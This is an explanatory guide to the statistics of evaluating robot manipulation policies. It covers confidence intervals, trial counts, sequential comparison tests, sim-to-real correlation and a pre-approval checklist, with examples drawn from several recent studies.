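Suppose the robot touches the light in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90 percent, but its true rate, meaning its success rate over a very large number of trials, could be quite different. A 95 percent *confidence interval* gives a range of true rates that fit the result. Calculated with the standard exact method, the interval here is 68 to 99 percent. A robot with a true rate of 68 percent would succeed 18 or more times in about 2.5 percent of 20-trial sets, and 18 or fewer successes would be about equally rare at a true rate of 99 percent.

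More trials narrow the interval, though slowly:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

The uncertainty is greatest when the success rate is near 50 percent. *RoboLab* calculates that with 10 trials, the interval at that rate extends about 30 points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials to detect differences of less than 10 points on a single task.

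An owner mostly needs to know how badly the robot might perform, so the lower end of the interval matters more than the upper end. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) develops lower bounds that fall as little as possible below the true success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a policy that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76 percent, with a lower bound of about 64 percent.

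A robot that succeeds in every test trial may still fail later. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on f of roughly 3/n, so after 60 trials without a failure, the robot could still fail about 5 percent of the time. *Physical AI* gives limits of 13.9 percent after 20 perfect trials and 5.8 percent after 50.

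An assessor can use the same formula to plan a test. If the robot succeeds in 59 out of 59 trials, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it meets the owner's requirement of a 95 percent success rate. A required rate of 99 percent would take 299 successes in a row, and 99.9 percent would take almost 3,000.

Such a test also rejects many good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 99 percent completes 59 trials without a failure only about 55 percent of the time. If the assessor instead plans 93 trials and allows one failure, the standard of proof is the same, but this robot passes about 76 percent of the time. The assessor has to choose the rule before starting, because running 59 trials, seeing one failure and only then extending the test to 93 gives a weak robot two chances to pass.

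These calculations assume independent trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, the robot starts each job in the scene that the earlier jobs left behind. If it knocks over a box of parts during the first of 20 jobs, it may fail the other 19 for that reason alone. Five runs of 20 jobs then provide much less information than 100 independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends calculating intervals from whole runs or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

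### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because chance affects both results. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent. With that many trials, the test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference of that size.

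Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies on a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83 percent) and the other in 11 of 17 (65 percent). Assuming at the start that every true success rate was equally likely, they calculated an 11 percent probability that the policy with the lower score was in fact the better one. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would leave almost no doubt about which was better. A success rate is therefore of little use to an owner without the number of trials. *Physical AI* also cites an audit of results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, which found that many reported improvements weren't statistically significant.

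Comparing many policies makes false alarms more likely. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so if all seven are equally good and each comparison has a 5 percent error rate, about one pair will appear to differ by chance. The Toyota team used a stricter limit for each pair, so that the whole set of comparisons on a task had a 5 percent error rate.

It is a mistake to run a few more trials after an unclear result and then repeat a standard test. An evaluator who tests for a difference five times as the results come in, each time at the usual 5 percent level, will declare a false winner in about 14 percent of comparisons between equal policies.

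*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first chooses the maximum number of trials and the total risk of a false verdict, for example 500 trials and 5 percent. STEP spreads this risk evenly, so in this example each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk it may have used so far. Before testing begins, a computer finds the combinations of successes that would be unlikely enough for equally good policies that the evaluator can stop. At each point, it includes as many of these combinations as the risk allows. During the test, the evaluator only has to look up the current score.

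Snyder and colleagues used STEP to compare two versions of a towel-folding policy, one of which had trained for much longer. Over 50 trials each, the versions succeeded 56 and 92 percent of the time. STEP detected the difference after the first 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials they had set. They also compared one policy's performance on a familiar and an unfamiliar set of spill-cleaning scenes, where it succeeded 80 and 28 percent of the time. STEP detected that difference after 8 to 13 trials per set.

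Small differences remained hard to detect. In two comparisons on a real robot that had to put a carrot on a plate, the candidates succeeded in 59 versus 68 percent of trials, and in 68 versus 76 percent. No sequential method could decide either comparison within 100 trials of each candidate. An undecided result is still useful to an owner, who can then choose between the candidates by their price, speed or types of failure.

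### Two large evaluations

The Toyota team tested whether a policy learns a task better if it first trains on many other tasks. They trained general policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on single tasks and compared them with policies trained on each task from scratch. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, they usually ran 200 per combination.

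The policies with broad training did better when results were combined over all tasks, but differences on single tasks were harder to find. On tasks that were part of the broad training, in ordinary conditions, these policies were significantly better on 2 of 3 real tasks and 3 of 16 simulated ones. When the team changed the conditions, for example by changing the objects, the policies were better on 2 of 5 real tasks and 10 of 16 simulated ones. Testing only in ordinary conditions would have missed most of their advantage in simulation.

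Measuring partial progress also revealed differences that success rates didn't. On five long real-world tasks that were new to the general policies, the two kinds of policy could be told apart by success rate on two tasks and by the share of completed steps on four. The team also found an odd failure in one of its logs. In the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a policy with broad training never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. It didn't have this problem in the altered conditions, so a harder test would not have revealed it.

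The results apply to the specific saved policies the team tested, because the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. This hardly matters to an owner who will use one of those policies, but is more important for a trainer who wants to repeat the method.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks instead of standardizing them. The evaluators worked at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server gave the evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and stated and explained a preference. An algorithm then combined the preferences into a ranking, taking into account that some tasks are easy or difficult for every policy.

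The team collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they also asked the evaluators to run the other five policies on each task, which made 4,284 rollouts in all. The ranking from the comparisons agreed with the complete results much better than did a conventional evaluation with 44 runs per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

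This check favors RoboArena somewhat, because the complete results came from the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used different ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also criticizes RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The larger limitation for an owner is that a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of tasks makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and that developers might eventually tune their policies to the ranking.

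Preferences added information beyond the progress scores. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more quickly or confidently.

### Can simulated trials replace real ones?

A computer can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but their results are useful only if they predict what happens on the real robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, a 2024 study, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that look much like the real test scenes. Policies that succeeded more often on the real robot generally did so in SIMPLER too, and on all but one task the policies ranked in the same order in both. Success in SIMPLER also predicted real success much better than prediction loss did.

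The study weighted errors in the simulator's ranking of policies by how much they matter. For each policy, it found the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences across all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 75 and 30 percent of the time in reality. If the simulator swaps the top two, the average is about 3 points. If it swaps the bottom two, the average is 30 points. The second error matters more because an owner who trusted the simulator could choose a much worse policy.

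Later results were less consistent. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing policies automatically on real robots, compared the SIMPLER simulator with 50 real rollouts per policy and task. The simulator matched reality well on a drawer-opening task. But when the task was to put an eggplant in a sink, a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly in simulation and often succeeded on the real robot. A simulator that is accurate for one policy may not be accurate for another, and an assessor who relied on it here would have rejected a good policy.

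The rules of the test can also cause a mismatch between simulated and real results. The Toyota team found two tasks on which every policy did better in reality than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug right side up, the simulator stopped each run at a time limit, while the human operator let the real robot continue. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, their success rate fell to about the same level as in simulation. The team had no explanation for the gap on the other task, putting a kiwi in the center of a table.

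Realistic images don't prove that a simulator is accurate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) emphasizes paired measurements, in which the assessor tests the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compares the results. The assessor can also use the paired runs to correct the simulator's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to get a narrow confidence interval for real performance when making this correction.

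In a simple version, a policy might succeed in 85 percent of 2,000 simulated runs. The assessor then repeats 60 of the starting positions on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 45 of them, compared with 50 of the same 60 in the simulator. The simulated success rate was too high by 5 runs in 60, or about 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 77 percent.

If the simulated and real results differed in only 7 of the 60 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 60 real runs alone would have a margin of 11 points, and the assessor would need about 100 real runs to match the corrected estimate. If simulated and real results were unrelated, the corrected estimate's margin would grow to about 14 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator.

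### The cost of real trials

Many researchers object that sound statistics require more real trials than anyone has time to run. Snyder and colleagues note that robot studies typically use 10 to 60 trials per setting, because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. At five minutes per trial, two sets of 356 trials would take about 59 hours.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials by stopping early when the difference between policies is large. A graded score can also reduce it, because it uses more of the information in each run than a pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a sequential test on graded scores reduced the number of real trials by about 45 percent. In one example, 18 graded trials established a difference that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials. However, the policy that gets further on average may still finish less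 often, so an owner who needs finished jobs should also require a minimum success rate.

Machines can also do much of the evaluators' work. *AutoEval* uses one trained model to detect success and a separate policy to reset the scene, which cuts human time by more than 99 percent. Its results closely matched those of human evaluators. Each trial still takes the robot just as long, and someone needs to check a sample of the automatic judgments for each new task. RoboArena spreads the work among laboratories. For each comparison that evaluators run, they get one comparison of their own policy in return.

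With any of these methods, proving that a rare failure is rare takes many runs. An owner who can't tolerate one serious accident in 1,000 runs would need almost 3,000 runs without one, and would have to start again after any change to the robot. It is usually more practical to make the accident physically impossible or less harmful, for example with a weaker motor, a fence or a separate emergency stop, and then test that protection directly.

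For less serious failures, the evaluator should weigh the time and money that testing takes against the harm a wrong choice would do. If a wrong choice would waste a day of work, 20 trials may be enough. If the owner is about to buy 500 robots, two weeks of testing is a small expense compared with the purchase.

### What success rates miss

A robot can complete its task but damage something on the way. In the energy bar test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues didn't count collisions with other objects as failures. They reported this, but a reader who saw only the success rates wouldn't know whether the robot had knocked anything over. An owner with glasses on the table should have collisions recorded separately.

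Near misses are also worth recording. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest writing safety rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that change over time. A computer can then check each run against a rule and calculate how close the robot came to breaking it. Suppose a moving arm must always stay at least 20 cm from a person. If its closest approach in a run is 23 cm, the margin is +3 cm, and if it is 18 cm, the margin is −2 cm. If two robots each complete 50 runs without breaking the rule, but the first has a smallest margin of 30 cm and the second 1 cm, the second is much more likely to break it soon.

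Robots may also find unsafe shortcuts. A light follower could reach the lamp faster by pushing through a curtain or driving along the edge of a staircase, which would raise its success rate if runs have a time limit. The assessor should watch complete runs, including successful ones, and especially the fastest.

Testing a new policy can be dangerous. In RoboArena, the organizers first check that a policy accepts and returns the right kind of data. A trained evaluator then runs it on a few tasks, ready to intervene. Only policies that pass go to the other laboratories.

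Finally, a robot may succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the light follower has learned to drive to one fixed point on the circle and wait there. The light always arrives within the owner's 60-second limit, so the robot passes the test without using its light sensors. If the owner moves the lamp's track by a meter, the light may never reach the point where the robot is waiting.

An assessor can test whether the robot is following the light by covering its sensors. If it still goes to the same point, it isn't following the light. Altered benchmarks reveal similar behavior in robots that follow written instructions. This behavior doesn't have to disqualify the robot. If the track is bolted to the floor, a fixed waiting point may even be the most reliable solution, but the owner needs to know that the robot depends on that point.

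### A checklist before signing off

The person who signs off should be able to answer yes to these questions, or write down why a particular one doesn't apply:

- **Requirement:** Did the owner agree to a definition of success, a time limit and a minimum success rate before testing began?
- **Feasibility:** Has someone shown by calculation or remote control that a robot with these sensors and motors can do the task in the hardest permitted conditions?
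- **Separate scores:** Do the records contain both the local score and the result of each run, and has the team explained any disagreement between them?
- **Conditions:** Did the starting positions, objects, lighting and speeds cover the conditions of use, with separate results for the difficult ones?
- **Version:** Did the team test the exact policy, software settings and hardware that the owner will receive, with learning off or its state on record? *Physical AI* points out that even a change in how often the robot chooses an action creates a different system.
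- **Judges:** Did someone other than the trainer judge the runs, without knowing which policy was running if there were several?
- **Numbers:** Does the report give successes and trials as whole numbers, and does the lower end of the interval meet the requirement?
- **Stopping rule:** Did the team choose the number of trials beforehand or use a test that allows early stopping, and did it report every discarded run?
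- **Simulation:** If simulated runs count toward the result, did the team compare them with real runs of this same policy?
- **Failures and damage:** Does the report list each type of failure, collision and near miss, and can the owner accept the worst of them?
- **Reason for success:** Has someone covered a sensor, moved an object or changed an instruction to check what the robot relies on?
- **Limits:** Does the approval state where it applies and what will require a new test?

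For the robot that waits 150 cm ahead of the light, an approval might read: "With learning off, the robot touches a lamp circling at 5 to 15 cm/s. It does so within 60 seconds, starting from the center of the circle, on tile, at night. It succeeded in all 59 trials. Any change to the floor, the lamp, the motors or the software requires a repeat of the test."
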